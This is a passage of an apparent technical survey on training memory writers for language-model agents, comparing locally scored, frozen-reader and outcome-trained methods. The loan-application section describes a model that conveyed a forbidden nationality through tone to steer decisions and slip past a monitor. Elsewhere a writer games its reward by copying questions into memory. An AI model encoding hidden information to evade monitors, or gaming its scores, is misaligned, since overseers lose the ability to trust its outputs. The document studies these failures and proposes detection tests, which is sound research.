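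The gold labels came from only 199 questions about one LoCoMo conversation and 130 built from LongMemEval's source material. Training the distiller on only the LongMemEval questions lowered accuracy on LoCoMo's answerable questions from 88.3% to 79.7%, level with the best competing system. Some of what the distiller learned was evidently specific to the kind of conversation it had trained on.

### All-in-One Memory rewards coverage of the evidence

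*All-in-One Memory* divides a history into events, each with a pointer to its source. For each question, a trained agent searches the events, then adds a note to a temporary working memory, skips the results or stops. A fixed reader answers from the notes, but its answers don't affect the agent's reward.

The judge's first training stage uses the gold evidence that the working memory does not yet contain. If $\mathcal{E}^*$ is all the gold evidence and $\mathcal{W}_t$ is the working memory at step $t$, this is

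$$\mathcal{E}_t^{\text{miss}} = \mathcal{E}^* \setminus \text{Src}(\mathcal{W}_t)$$

where $\text{Src}$ gives the source passages behind the notes. Fixed rules score a search by how much of this missing evidence it finds, and a note by how much it adds. Finding the allergy message a second time therefore earns no further credit for coverage. The agent's reward averages the judge's scores within each type of action and then across types, so that a long series of searches cannot outweigh one bad decision to stop.

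Coverage rules can miss false content. In one example, two sets of notes about an adoption meeting cited the correct message and got perfect coverage scores, although one included details from a different event. The developers therefore had a stronger language model rescore individual steps and trained the judge to favor that model's scores over the rules' scores. On another question, the resulting judge gave 0.92 to notes that kept to a planned camping trip and 0.54 to notes that confused it with a past trip, although both sets had the same coverage.

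The trained agent reached an F1 of 61.0 on LoCoMo, compared with 55.8 before training and 58.7 for Mem-T, the best earlier system in the comparison. Without the coverage stage it scored 57.9, and without the rescoring stage 58.8. Under the grades set out earlier, this is label-scored training, because the judge receives the gold evidence and the correct answer but not the reader's answer. The result shows that such training can improve an agent that selects evidence for a known question. It is weaker evidence about a writer working in session 1, because nobody can mark the gold evidence at that point.

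### Why a retriever's mistakes can be undone

A retriever leaves the store unchanged, so the reader can reword a failed search and try again. Developers who find a pattern of errors can also retrain the retriever and use the new version on every old record. DeferMem and *All-in-One Memory* keep this advantage for their notes because they write each note for one question and keep the source. A memory writer's omission, however, becomes permanent once the system deletes the conversation.

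If a retriever misses an entry 30% of the time, independently for each wording of the request, three differently worded searches would all miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if the writer drops the entry 30% of the time, searching more often doesn't reduce that loss. Real retrieval errors are less independent, since a retriever that places allergies far from restaurants will tend to miss an allergy entry however the restaurant request is worded.

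In 26.7% of the positive pairs from the ITER runs, the agent had skipped the document when an earlier search returned it, then opened it after a later search and found it useful. A system that deleted whatever the agent skipped the first time would have lost those documents.

Errors in stored notes can also cause wrong answers even when retrieval is good. In one example from *All-in-One Memory*, Mem-T had recorded that Deborah was five years old, when the conversation was about Luna. Mem-T later retrieved relevant evidence, but the false entry still led to a wrong answer. *All-in-One Memory* went back to the source and answered correctly, though its developers chose the example.

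The same difference makes steering easier to detect in a retriever than in a writer. An auditor can compare what a retriever showed with everything it could have shown, and can rerun the request with another retriever. The auditor needs the original conversation to see what a writer left out.

A search can be repeated, but the reader may never repeat it. In session 9, nothing prompts the reader to search for an allergy it has never seen, and a corrected search comes too late once the traveller has eaten the wrong dish. Keeping the raw record also preserves sensitive details that a short note would have left out. If developers delete the record to protect privacy, the retriever can recover only what the writer kept.

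## Scoring the writer through a frozen reader

Target notes and relevance labels both depend on someone's prediction of what the reader will need. Developers can test part of that prediction by giving the writer's notes to a frozen reader and scoring how it uses them. Because the reader is frozen, improvements in its ability can't mask a poor memory, but its behaviour now affects the writer's score.

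The reader's task determines how much this setup allows outcome-steering. If the reader answers a question about a stated fact, the writer can get the maximum score by recording that fact. If the reader makes a judgement, such as whether to approve a loan, the writer may score higher by influencing the judgement than by informing it.

### Questions written from the conversation

Fei and colleagues trained Tencent's memory writer, Hy-Memory-30B-A3B, by scoring it through a frozen reader. The writer worked inside three existing memory frameworks: Mem0, MemOS and Tencent's Hy-Memory. During training, it processed each conversation in chunks of about ten turns, with up to five chunks in a window.

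1. Before training, a language model read the conversation and wrote questions about it, with reference answers and marking instructions.
2. The writer went through all the chunks in a window and updated the memory after each one.
3. For each question, the framework retrieved entries from the memory, and a frozen answer model replied using only those entries.
4. A frozen judge compared the reply with the reference answer and could give partial credit.

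The judge never saw the retrieved entries. If it had only checked whether they contained the answer, an outdated entry that misled the reader might not have lowered the writer's score.

Most of the questions are probes, which test whether the memory kept what one chunk introduced. Fei and colleagues built them around typical failures, such as a lost name or number, a reversed negation, or a small detail omitted in favour of the main topic. For session 1 of the travel example, a probe might ask what the traveller cannot eat. The question-writing model also received facts from the two preceding chunks, so it could resolve phrases like "that project" and avoid testing a chunk on old information. Giving it the whole history used 33 times as many input tokens and made the extracted facts vaguer. With only two chunks of background, each fact contained 25% more proper nouns and 59% more numbers.

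Probes alone would favour a writer that stores everything, so Fei and colleagues added trap questions about material that does not belong in a long-term memory, such as the assistant's generic encouragement. The correct reply to a trap is that the memory holds no such record. There are only 8,599 traps, about one for every seven chunks, compared with 164,576 probes. A writer that passed every probe and failed every trap would still answer 95% of the questions correctly. A separate penalty on memory growth therefore has to provide much of the incentive not to store everything.

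Outcome questions need facts from several chunks. An example is whether a restaurant that the sister suggests in chunk 3 suits the traveller, whose allergy came up in chunk 1. The judge gives each source chunk credit for the share of its evidence that the reader's answer recovered. If the answer mentions the sister's suggestion but misses the allergy, only chunk 3 earns credit. The language model wrote the questions and reference answers from the conversation in advance, so despite their name, outcome questions don't measure how a real task turned out.

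### Working out one chunk's score

The score for chunk $t$ combines the three parts:

$$s_t = \text{probes}_t + 2\,\text{outcome}_t - 0.3\,\text{penalty}_t$$

The first term is the average mark on the chunk's probes and traps, and the second is its average credit from outcome questions. The penalty depends on how many tokens the memory gained relative to the length of the chunk. Each framework has an amount of growth that is free and a higher amount that brings the full penalty. If $x$ is the position between those two limits, from 0 to 1, then

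$$\text{penalty}_t = \frac{e^{3x} - 1}{e^3 - 1}$$

Suppose session 1 is a single chunk with three probes and one trap. The writer passes three of the four, which gives 0.75. The answers to outcome questions recover half of the chunk's evidence, which gives 0.5. The memory grows halfway from the free limit to the full-penalty limit, so $x$ is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.18. The total is 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.18, or about 1.70. The failed question lowers the total by 0.25, compared with about 0.05 for the memory growth.

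The full formula can also give a chunk discounted credit for the probes of later chunks. Fei and colleagues set the discount factor to zero to keep noisy later scores from affecting earlier writes. Training then compares the chunk's score with those of seven other attempts at the same position and reinforces the better ones. At the end of the window, the attempt with the highest total supplies the memory for the next one.

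This scheme can penalize the wrong write. Marking starts only when the whole window is complete, so if the writer stores the allergy in chunk 1 and deletes it in chunk 4, the failed probe lowers chunk 1's score but does not directly lower chunk 4's. A chunk can also get undeserved credit, for instance if a later chunk repeated the allergy and the reader took it from there. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that recovering a fact does not prove which write produced the answer.

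Credit also stops at the end of the window. If session 9 falls in a later window, nothing that happens there can change the score of the note from session 1.

### A gain without a breakdown

Fei and colleagues tested the writer on six measures in each framework, using a fixed fifth of the benchmark data. They changed only the writer and kept the retrieval settings, answer model and judge the same. These are the average scores:

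| Framework | Base model | Trained writer |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 40.20 | 54.02 |
| Hy-Memory | 50.39 | 60.55 |
| MemOS | 49.05 | 50.51 |
| EverMemOS (not used in training) | 50.98 | 56.89 |
| Average | 47.66 | 55.49 |

Claude Opus 5 averaged 54.62 as the writer in the same frameworks. The improvement on EverMemOS indicates that the writer learned more than the formats of its training frameworks. Scores there rose by about 15 points on a travel benchmark and 17 on questions about code, but fell from 81 to 76 on LongMemEval.

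The 7.8-point average gain can't be credited to the frozen reader alone. Before reinforcement learning, the writer was trained to imitate Hy3, a larger model from which it could also have inherited traits, and Fei and colleagues don't report the writer's score after that stage. The finished writer beat Hy3's average of 51.63 by nearly four points, which suggests that reinforcement learning added something. Fei and colleagues left controlled tests of the traps, the growth penalty, the credit rule and the chunk-by-chunk comparison to future work, so it is unclear which parts of the score matter.

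### Other ways to use a fixed reader

Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, addressed the credit problem more directly. Their writer reads a scientific paper in chunks and rewrites a memory of at most 256 tokens after each one. A frozen reader then uses the memory to extract items such as methods and datasets, and the training software scores the extractions against fixed labels. To credit a rewrite, the software runs the reader with the old memory and with the new one, on the current chunk and on every chunk still to come. If $F_{t,j}$ is the reader's score on chunk $j$ with the memory from step $t$, and $N$ is the number of chunks, the gain from rewrite $t$ is

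$$\text{MG}_t = \sum_{j=t}^{N} \left(F_{t,j} - F_{t-1,j}\right)$$

Suppose three chunks remain. The reader scores 0.5 on each with the old memory, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 with the new one. The rewrite's gain is 0.3, and the writer gets no credit for the 1.5 points the reader already scored with the old memory. Training also adds the gains of later rewrites, since each memory shapes the ones after it.

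Training the writer raised the reader's F1 for entities from 37.8 to 51.3 and cut the average memory from 202 tokens to 43. A version that credited each rewrite only for its effect on the current chunk did not consistently beat a reader with no memory. For this task, testing the memory on later chunks was evidently worth the extra computation.

Some designs need no labelled questions. *SUMONE* (2026) hides parts of an agent's old history and has a frozen model reconstruct them from the writer's summary and the remaining history. The reward is the quality of the reconstruction, with a penalty for length. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) also trains a model to summarise without using task outcomes, and a frozen solver computes the reward. Shen and Li's writer for text games also learns through a frozen reader, but from game decisions.

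A related score measures how much the memory helps a model to predict the right answer. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, defined it as

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\Big[\log p(y^* \mid x, M) - \log p(y^* \mid x)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the question, $M$ is the final memory and $|y^*|$ is the number of tokens in the correct answer $y^*$. If the answer is one token long and the memory raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the score is ln 8, or about 2.08. InfoMem is not a frozen-reader system, because the model that supplies the probabilities is the one in training. The score is also only an addition to the reward for correct answers, and it applies only to runs that got the answer right. On LongMemEval, accuracy was 12.8% with this addition and 10.0% with the answer reward alone, both for a small model with 1.5 billion weights.

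Han and colleagues also tried scoring the memory by how well it predicted the question instead of the answer. The model soon learned to copy the question into its memory, and accuracy on LongMemEval fell to 8.0%. A writer can therefore exploit this kind of score by making the scored text easier to predict, without affecting any real decision.

Running a reader is expensive when the task is long. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGYM*, put the cost of one coding episode at $2.10 and trained a small classifier, MemRM, to replace the reader. MemRM estimates whether an agent would behave the same way after a given compression of its history. Its training labels recorded whether the original task succeeded, whether deliberately damaged summaries changed the agent's next action, and what a language model judged the summary had left out. On held-out coding data, MemRM scored 0.985 at ranking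 safe compressions above harmful ones, where 0.5 is chance. On unfamiliar memory methods and on web browsing, it scored about 0.43 overall. Xu and colleagues left training a memory writer on MemRM's scores to future work. Such a writer would learn partly from outcomes, because some of the labels record task success.

### Loan applications with one forbidden fact

The clearest evidence that a writer can exploit a frozen reader comes from an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues that did not involve a memory system. A language model handled synthetic loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application as a list of relevant factors, leaving out the applicant's nationality as instructed. It then accepted or rejected the application, seeing only this list. The first step resembles a memory writer and the second a reader.

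The researchers built the data so that the forbidden fact, nationality, would help predict the right answer. They labelled each application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped a random 30% of the labels. Finally, they gave all applicants now labelled "accept" one nationality and all those labelled "reject" another. Nationality therefore predicted the right answer 100% of the time, compared with 70% for cash flow.

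A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. An agent that relied on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while an agent with access to the nationality could average 1. A frozen monitor model penalised the rewritten application for any direct or indirect mention of nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues compared three ways of training the rewriting step:

| Training | What rewards the rewriting step | Does nationality affect the decision? |
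|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The monitor's rating and the later loan decision | Yes |
| Step-local reward | The monitor's rating only | No |
| Frozen decision-maker | The result of a frozen model's decision on the rewritten application | Yes |

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored well above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Under the step-local reward, it scored about 0.4, roughly the best possible without information about nationality. Both setups used the same monitor and the same reward for decisions, but in the step-local setup the decision reward trained only the decision step, so the rewriting step was not rewarded for improving the decision's score.

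To confirm that nationality was causing the decisions, the researchers changed the nationality on each application, kept every other detail and the original label, and ran the agent again. An agent that ignored nationality would do as well as before, while one that followed nationality alone would drop from 1 to −1. The agent from ordinary reinforcement learning did much worse after the swap, and the agent with the step-local reward did about as well as before.

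The rewritten applications from ordinary training did not state the nationality, but their general tone varied with it, and the decision step responded to the tone. A reader who saw only one version would have had little reason to suspect this, because the stated facts were accurate and the influence was visible only when versions were compared.

A mistake in one run suggests that the monitor didn't cause the model to hide the information. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it and still conveyed it through tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training, so it found the hidden route first.

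### Why the influence came back

In the third condition, Farquhar and colleagues kept the training step-local but changed how they scored the rewriting step. They gave each rewritten application to a frozen decision-maker and used the result of its decision as the reward. The swap test again showed that nationality affected the decisions.

The decision-maker still responded to tone after it was frozen. Its reaction to a favourable description stayed much the same throughout training, so the rewriting step had a consistent response to learn from. Whenever a change in tone moved the frozen model towards the labelled answer, the reward went up and training reinforced the change. In terms of Theorem 3.1, the frozen model's decision had become part of the approval, which a step-local agent still has an incentive to control.

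A further test distinguished this kind of influence from cooperation between the two steps. The researchers gave rewritten applications from ordinary training to an untrained copy of the model. Early on, the copy earned nearly as much reward as the agent's own decision step, so the rewritten applications relied on reactions the model already had. Later, the copy earned only about half as much, because the agent's decision step had learned to get more out of the rewritten applications than the copy could.

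A frozen reader cannot adapt to the writer in this way, but training still rewards the writer for exploiting any of the reader's existing habits that affect the score.

A model that predicts the outcome can cause the same problem even when no reader runs. Farquhar and colleagues describe a prediction market that forecasts how well each rewritten application will do. Traders who notice the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high reward, and training the writer on that forecast would reinforce hiding it. A classifier such as MemRM could have the same effect if it learned from task results that certain phrasings lead to success.

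### Do the notes work for other readers?

If a writer has mainly learned the habits of one reader, its notes should lose much of their value when developers replace that reader. Tang and colleagues trained their writer with one frozen reader, Qwen3-14B, and then tested it with six readers from four model families. Memory raised entity F1 for all of them:

| Reader | No memory | With the trained writer | Gain |
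|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (used in training) | 40.0 | 51.3 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3 | 44.5 | 10.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 38.3 | 46.6 | 8.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 34.5 | 41.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.2 | 50.7 | 5.5 |
| Nemo-12B | 39.3 | 42.0 | 2.7 |

The reader used in training gained the most, so the writer may have specialised to it a little. But readers differ in how well they use any memory, and these figures can't separate the two explanations. Most of what the writer learned was clearly useful to more than one model.

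Tang and colleagues also trained a writer and reader together, both based on the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B. On extracting entities, the trained reader scored 44.7 without memory and 44.9 with it. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 34.3 without memory, so nearly all of the improvement came from training the reader. Fei and colleagues froze their reader so that this kind of improvement couldn't be mistaken for a better writer.

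*MemLife* (2026), a memory system for long first-person video, reports a similar pattern. Pairing a trained writer with an untrained reader gave the highest accuracy on an unfamiliar benchmark. Training the reader improved accuracy mainly on the benchmark it was trained for.

These results are good evidence against a private code between writer and reader, but weaker evidence against steering, because many readers respond in similar ways. A favourable tone probably sways most language models, and most people, so a slanted note could pass a test with six different readers.

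### What a writer gains by steering a factual answer

The loan experiment was designed to reward steering. To see how far its result applies to other tasks, one can compare the best score possible with any note to the best score possible with a fair note, meaning an accurate one that contains only permitted information. For loans, the difference was 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 points per application. For a probe about the traveller's allergy, the difference is zero, because a fair note can earn full marks by recording the allergy.

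In both cases, the writer still has a control incentive on the frozen reader's answer. But the probe rewards the writer for getting the reader to state a fact from the conversation. The restaurant the reader later books doesn't affect that reward, because none of the questions depends on a booking.

Hy-Memory's writer also has less information about its test than the loan writer had. Every rewritten application led to the same kind of decision, so one change in tone could help thousands of times. Hy-Memory's writer doesn't get the questions in advance, and a chunk's score can depend on several of them, so a slant that helped with one answer could easily hurt another. *InfoMem*'s writer has more opportunity to slant its memory, because it gets the question while it builds the memory.

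The difference is no longer zero when the reference answer is wrong. If the question-writing model recorded a peanut allergy where the traveller had said tree nuts, an accurate note would lose marks. A single error would have little effect on the writer, but a consistent one would train it to repeat the mistake. Fei and colleagues filtered the questions and checked that the judge ranked good, partial and wrong answers in the right order, but they had not yet asked people to audit a random sample.

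The writer may also drop qualifications. Suppose the traveller says that a doctor suspects a penicillin allergy and that test results are due next week. "Allergic to penicillin" is shorter and may be enough for a probe that tests only which drug to avoid. The accurate version uses more of the growth allowance and could lead the reader to hedge. Some of Hy-Memory's probes test scope and meaning, which should catch some of these omissions. Han and colleagues warn of the same problem in *InfoMem*, whose score could favour memories that point strongly to the expected answer but omit important caveats.

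Questions that call for judgement bring the problem closer to the loan case. The conversation may not contain the answer to "Which hotel would the traveller prefer?", as it does for "Which hotel did the traveller book?" If the reference answer reflects a preference of the model that wrote the question, or a record of which hotels earned good ratings, the reader may not be able to reach it from a fair note. The writer can then score higher by making one hotel sound better. Fixing the answer in advance does not prevent this, since the loan labels were fixed in advance too.

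Developers could check for hidden influence with a version of the swap test. They would change a detail that should not matter, such as the traveller's nationality, rerun the writer and the frozen reader, and see whether answers to unrelated questions change. They would need many pairs of runs because language models vary from one run to the next, but a consistent difference across those pairs would reveal hidden influence. The benchmark scores that Fei and colleagues report measure accuracy, which can rise with or without such influence. In the loan experiment, a score above 0.4 was a warning only because the researchers had built the data and knew the limit for an honest agent. Developers who train on real conversations rarely know that limit.

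## How much usefulness over long tasks is lost

Training a writer without the end-task reward removes much of its incentive to steer, but it may also leave the reader with a worse memory. The loss from local training is how much less useful the memory is when the writer is trained on a local score than when the same writer is trained on outcomes. Only a few experiments come close to measuring this loss. Theory and most experiments address the gap between a written memory and the full history, which any short memory has to some degree, however its writer was trained.

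### A guarantee for memories that predict well

An agent loses nothing by reading a memory instead of the full history if both support the same predictions. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues worked out how much an agent can lose when the memory's predictions are only nearly as good. They call a memory that meets their conditions an approximate information state.

Let $h$ be the full history, $m$ the memory of it and $a$ an action. For every possible history and every action, the memory must predict the next reward $R$ to within $\varepsilon$ and the next memory $m'$ to within $\delta$:

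$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid h, a] - \hat{r}(m, a)\,\big| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \sum_{m'} \big|\,P(m' \mid h, a) - \hat{P}(m' \mid m, a)\,\big| \le \delta$$

Here $\hat{r}$ and $\hat{P}$ are predictions made from the memory alone. The theorem also holds if the sum is replaced by certain other distances between probability distributions.

Now suppose a planner uses these predictions to find the best action for each memory. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. Subramanian and colleagues' Theorem 27 limits how far the agent's expected total reward can fall below the best that anyone could achieve with the full history:

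$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2\,(\varepsilon + \gamma \rho\, \delta)}{1-\gamma}$$

The constant $\rho$ is half the difference between the highest and lowest values that the planner assigns to any memory. The factor of 2 allows for a planner that overrates its own plan and underrates the best one. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, $\rho$ is at most $1/(2(1-\gamma))$, and the bound becomes

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

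With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total reward is at most 10. If both errors are 0.01, the reward errors reduce the total by at most 0.2 and the memory errors by at most 0.9, so the agent loses at most 1.1 of the best achievable total. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total can reach 100, but the same errors give a bound of 2 + 99 = 101, which is more than the agent could lose. To guarantee a loss below 10, the developers would have to reduce the memory error $\delta$ to about 0.0008.

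The guarantee is weakest for long tasks. An error about the next memory can arise at every step, and each one can distort the value of everything that follows, so this part of the bound grows with roughly the square of the task's length. The actual loss may be small even when the bound is large, because the bound assumes the worst case at every step. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) improves on an earlier version of the bound.

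The limit on the loss is lower when rewards arrive only at the end. The travel assistant has nine sessions and a single reward of 0 or 1 for the Lisbon dinner. Subramanian and colleagues' limit for tasks of fixed length is $2\varepsilon + 8\delta$ here, because the memory predicts its own next state eight times. With both errors at 0.01, the chance of a good dinner falls by at most 10 percentage points.

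### Why copying the text does not meet the conditions

A perfect copy of the history would satisfy both conditions, but it would save no space. Once a writer has to leave something out, a low reconstruction error is a poor guide to $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$.

Suppose two travellers' conversations differ only in that one mentioned a nut allergy, and the writer produces the same notes for both. For a dish with nuts, the reward should be 0 for the allergic traveller and 1 for the other. Identical notes lead to the same prediction for both, which must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5 and the bound guarantees nothing. The conditions apply to every history, but training losses are averages. Omitting the four tokens that mention the allergy barely changes the average reconstruction loss, and if allergies are rare, it barely changes the average reward error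 either. A reconstructor may also use its space for the wrong quantity even when it minimises its loss perfectly, as in the example with two Gaussian quantities.

A memory can also meet the conditions exactly and still be a poor record. In one of Subramanian and colleagues' examples, an operator can run, inspect, repair or replace a machine that wears out. The operator needs to remember only the machine's condition after the last inspection and how long ago that inspection was. Nobody could reconstruct the maintenance log from those two items, but the operator loses nothing by discarding it.

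Training a memory writer to predict comes closer to meeting the conditions than training it to copy. Subramanian and colleagues show that a memory can meet the second condition by predicting the next observation, as long as the writer can compute each new memory from the old one, the action and the new observation. This fits the earlier finding that text compressors often did better when they were trained to continue the text. Meeting the reward condition still requires a separate training signal, such as the one from MERLIN's return decoder.

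Subramanian and colleagues suggest training a memory on a weighted sum of the squared errors, $\lambda\varepsilon^2 + (1-\lambda)\delta^2$. Like MERLIN's return loss, this sum does not reward good outcomes, so in principle a writer can support near-optimal decisions without being rewarded for them. The guarantee also assumes that the reader plans perfectly from the memory's predictions, which a language model reading a page of notes does not do.

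### Cooking games with a 128-token memory

Shen and Li measured the loss directly in TextWorld cooking games. The player has to find three ingredients, cut and cook them as a recipe directs, and eat the meal. A single wrong cut or cooking method loses the game.

In each game, a scripted explorer visited every room, opened every container and door, and then read the cookbook. It wandered for 0, 10, 20 or 40 more steps before the reader took over. At every step, the writer replaced the memory with a new one of at most 128 tokens, and the software discarded the observation. The reader received only the goal, the memory, the current observation and the available commands.

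The writer and reader were separately trained copies of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. Shen and Li trained the reader to imitate the game's optimal actions and then froze it. With the full history and no added delay, the reader won 95.6% of the 90 test games.

In the original design, the explorer wandered before it read the cookbook, and 40 extra steps had no consistent effect on the memory's quality. The steps added no delay between the recipe and the reader's start, and they repeatedly showed the writer the contents of rooms it had already seen. Moving the walk to after the cookbook made the memory much worse. A long history is therefore a weak test of memory if the important facts keep reappearing in it. The allergy in the travel assistant example is a hard case because it comes up only once, in session 1.

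### Budget loss and write-time regret

The reader may make a bad decision because 128 tokens are too few or because the writer filled them with the wrong information. To distinguish these causes, Shen and Li compared three inputs to the reader at the same decision: the full history, the memory the writer had produced, and a memory of the same size written in hindsight. They had the untrained writer produce eight versions of the hindsight memory, each by compressing the whole history at once, and kept the one that gave the reader the highest probability of choosing the right action.

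Let $L(c)$ be the reader's loss with context $c$, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the right action. The total loss from using a written memory then splits into two parts:

$$L(\text{written}) - L(\text{history}) = \underbrace{L(\text{hindsight}) - L(\text{history})}_{\text{budget loss}} + \underbrace{L(\text{written}) - L(\text{hindsight})}_{\text{write-time regret}}$$

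Suppose the reader picks the right action with probability 0.9 from the full history, 0.8 from the hindsight memory and 0.2 from the written memory. The budget loss is ln(0.9/0.8), or about 0.12, and the write-time regret is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so almost all of the total loss in this case comes from the writer's choices.

The real results were similar. On the validation games, the average budget loss at 128 tokens was between −0.14 and 0.23, while the regret of the prompted writers ranged from 0.49 to 1.69. The hindsight memory is only a reference point, since a better memory can exist. Shen and Li's software built a better one from the game's true facts, including which ingredients still needed work and the route to the next room. This privileged memory averaged about 47 tokens, and the reader won nearly every game with it.

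The test results show how far the writers fell short of it:

| Memory (128 tokens, except full history) | Games won, no added delay | Games won, 40 added steps | Regret, no added delay | Regret, 40 added steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 95.6% | 94.4% | – | – |
| Privileged memory | 98.9% | 97.8% | – | – |
| Prompted summary | 3.3% | 0% | 0.79 | 1.66 |
| Prompted list of beliefs | 11.1% | 0% | 0.57 | 1.73 |
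| Summary with a hand-written rule | 14.4% | 2.2% | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Trained writer (mean of three runs) | 10.4% | 1.9% | 0.62 | 1.58 |
| Writer trained on game outcomes | 8.9% | 0% | 0.57 | 1.84 |

The hand-written rule required the writer to always keep the locations of food, tools and appliances, which doors and containers were open, and how the rooms connected. The rule relied on knowledge of the game that the trained writer did not receive.

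With no added delay, training raised success by 7.0 points over the same prompted summary, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 12.2. The three training runs won 3.3%, 15.6% and 12.2% of games, and the weakest run had done best on the validation games. Even the best writers lost most of their games, so all the memories compared here were poor.

One validation game illustrates a regret of this size. The cookbook's recipe was to chop and roast a red bell pepper, a carrot and a banana. The summary written then contained the whole recipe. Forty steps later, it instead held directions for getting back to the kitchen to look for the cookbook. The reader eventually fried the carrot instead of roasting it and lost the game.

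### The predictions that failed

Shen and Li wrote down their tests before training the writer, and they opened the test set once, in September 2026. At delays of 20 and 40 steps, they required the trained writer's win rate to be at least 8 percentage points higher than that of both the best prompted memory and the outcome-trained writer. Its win rate was 0.9 points higher than the hand-written rule's, which could easily be chance, and 1.5 points higher than the outcome-trained writer's.

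They had also required write-time regret to fall by at least 40% at those delays. It fell by 2%, from 1.50 to 1.47, and still increased as steeply with delay. A version of the score that covered 12 future decisions was supposed to beat one that covered a single decision, but it did not do so convincingly at long delays. The writer's advantage at those delays also disappeared with a second reader, though the advantage had been so small that this was a weak test.

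In the validation games, training helped early but not after many rewrites. One or two rewrites after the cookbook, the trained writers had 81% less regret than the untrained summary, and after three to five rewrites they had 52% less. After 40 to 59 rewrites, they had 38% more. In the test games, the early advantage was smaller and not statistically clear. The hand-written rule kept much of its advantage even after 40 rewrites.

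More space helped, although the privileged memory shows that a good writer would not have needed it. In separate test runs with 256 tokens, the writer with the hand-written rule won 30.0% of games with no added delay and 15.6% with a 40-step delay. One of the trained writers won 18.9% and 5.6%, respectively.

### Why keeping a fact earned no credit

To train the writer, Shen and Li had it propose several candidate memories at one step. Starting from each candidate, the current writer kept rewriting the memory through the recorded steps that followed. The frozen reader then used the resulting memories at up to 12 decisions within the next 40 steps. The candidate's score was the average log-probability the reader gave to the right actions. Training made high-scoring candidates more likely than low-scoring ones.

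Carrying the candidate memory forward through later rewrites was essential, because a memory helps only to the extent that its content survives them. The score that did this had a correlation of 0.48 with who won the game, or 0.26 with added delays. A score that needed less compute gave the reader the candidate followed by the raw observations since then, and it had almost no correlation with who won (at most 0.07).

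This dependence also explains the failure at long delays. Suppose the current writer has a 0.8 probability of keeping the recipe at each rewrite. The recipe then has a 33% chance of surviving five rewrites, about a 1% chance of surviving 20, and roughly a one in 7,500 chance of surviving 40. If the reader needs the recipe only after 40 rewrites, a candidate that keeps it today scores almost the same as one that drops it, because later rewrites will almost certainly lose it anyway. If the probability were 0.99, the recipe would have a 67% chance of surviving 40 rewrites, and keeping it today would clearly raise the score.

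Shen and Li found this pattern in their training data. At 51% of the points after the cookbook, none of the six candidate rewrites contained any recipe instructions, because the existing memory had already lost them all. With 40 added steps, the share was 67%. The candidates contained different amounts of the recipe at only 9% of points. At those points, the more complete candidate scored higher 28% of the time, and the less complete one scored higher 29% of the time.

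They tried leaving out the points where the recipe was already gone. This gave the writer clearer comparisons and produced their best writer on the validation games, but it did not reduce regret at long delays. They suggest either scoring candidates under a continuation that keeps what the candidate keeps, or starting with short delays and lengthening them gradually.

Training on the final result would not automatically solve the problem. An end-task reward can credit 40 good rewrites together, but only if some attempt makes all 40. With the probabilities above, a group of eight attempts would almost never include such an attempt, and all eight would usually fail for the same reason.

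A fidelity score can avoid this difficulty if the checker compares each new memory with a list of everything worth keeping so far. Dropping the recipe then lowers the score immediately, whatever later rewrites do. DeltaMem's reward works this way within each session, and the hand-written rule does something similar by repeating its instruction at every step. If the checker uses only the latest observation, the writer gets no credit for preserving the recipe. A fidelity score that covers old facts could therefore teach a writer to retain facts for longer than a usefulness score for individual writes would, provided someone knows which facts belong on the list. Shen and Li did not train a writer with such a fidelity score.

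### What the outcome-trained variant leaves open

Neither the writer that won 10.4% nor the one that won 8.9% learned from fidelity, so the table doesn't show how fidelity compares with task reward. The higher-scoring writer learned from the frozen reader's loss on correct actions, so it belongs with the frozen-reader methods.

The outcome variant compared candidates at one write, continued the game from each, and preferred the one with the better final score. It never adjusted a whole sequence of rewrites together, as full reinforcement learning over many steps would. It also had only 370 to 600 usable pairs per round because so many groups of candidates tied, compared with roughly 3,400 to 4,500 for the main version of the reader-loss score.

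That main version is a fairer comparison than the 10.4% writer, which also used the improved choice of training points. It won 7.8% of games with no added delay and 1.1% at 40 steps, against 8.9% and 0% for the outcome variant. Each difference is one game out of 90. The experiment gives no sign that rewarding single writes for the final score makes a better writer, but it is weak evidence about what full end-to-end training could do.

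### Systems that train the writer on outcomes

Several systems, including MEM1, Memory-R1 and Memory-R2, train memory on the results of whole tasks. Shen and Li describe MEM1 (2025) as an agent that learns to keep a memory of constant size through end-to-end reinforcement learning. Zheng, McKee and colleagues (2025) write in *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* that MEM1 outperformed A-MEM, a prompt-based system of linked notes.

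To measure how much usefulness is lost by leaving out the end-task reward, researchers have to train the same writer with and without it. Comparing a trained system with a prompted one shows only whether training helps, but two of the studies described earlier come close to isolating the reward's effect. Memory-R1's outcome-trained version beat the one trained to imitate GPT-5 by 0.4 or 3.9 points, depending on the base model, but the two versions' readers were also trained differently.

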